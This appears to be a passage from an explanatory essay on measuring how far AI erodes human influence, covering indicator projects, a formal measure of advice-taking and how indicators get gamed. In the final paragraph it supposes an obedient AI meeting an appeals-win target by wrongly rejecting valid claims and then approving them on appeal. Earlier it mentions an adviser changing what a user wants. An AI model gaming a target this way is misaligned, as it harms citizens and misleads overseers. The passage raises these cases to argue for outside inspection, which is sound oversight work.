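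The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and other parts of society. Such figures are easier to collect than evidence about who has the power to decide, but they may mostly measure adoption. Programmers who have AI write all their code may be able to build more of what they want, or they may no longer understand what they are building. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests also interviewing users and checking whether people can still predict what a system will do.

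Oberman offers a formal measure for one person who takes advice from AI. It compares what she can expect to achieve now with what she could have achieved without the adviser. It judges both by the goals she had at the start, so an adviser can't improve its score by changing what she wants. But good advice improves the score even if it leaves her less able to resist bad advice later. A version for the agency would need a record of what citizens wanted in 2028, and would have to allow for changes of mind that had nothing to do with AI.

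According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), *Gradual Disempowerment* prioritized research on telling helpful uses of AI from harmful ones, finding the thresholds beyond which people lose too much influence, and measuring how well remedies work. The 2026 paper suggests that forecasting trends, or following the same institutions for years, might detect a loss of influence before its worst effects.

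Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has proposed a research programme on indicators. He wants researchers to find relevant features of the world, work out how to measure and forecast them, and combine them into a representative set that allows for important things nobody can measure. He would also adapt the indicators to their users. Governments, for example, need figures they can understand, but may have reasons to reduce people's influence. Douglas wasn't working on this project, but called it the one he most wished he could do himself.

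Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that some of his co-authors, including Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, had started on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. They want to turn vague claims about lost influence into concrete questions that experts and forecasters can answer. Duvenaud thinks this is very hard, because someone has to define what it means for a group to want something and be unable to get it.

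His own example, which he gave to 80,000 Hours, was a sharp fall in sexually transmitted diseases. It might mean that public health had improved, or that people had withdrawn into virtual reality and stopped meeting one another. Good news can also be misleading. A turkey fed every day seems to have more and more evidence that the farmer is on its side, until he kills it.

Indicators can become less reliable once people have a reason to influence them. In 2014, inspectors found that a hospital for American veterans in Phoenix had left about 1,700 patients off its official waiting list. The hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days for a first appointment, but patients in the inspectors' sample had waited an average of 115 days. Duvenaud expects similar fights over measures of disempowerment. If people tracked the share of economic output that goes to humans, human-AI hybrids might demand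 to count as human. The share could then stay high even if people as we know them received very little.

The agency's indicators have the same weakness. If the minister required officials to overrule 2% of decisions, they could meet the target by changing trivial ones. If she told an obedient AI to make sure citizens won 30% of their appeals, it might reject valid claims and then approve them on appeal. Outside inspectors could make such manipulation harder by choosing the planted errors themselves and picking the district for each manual drill without warning.
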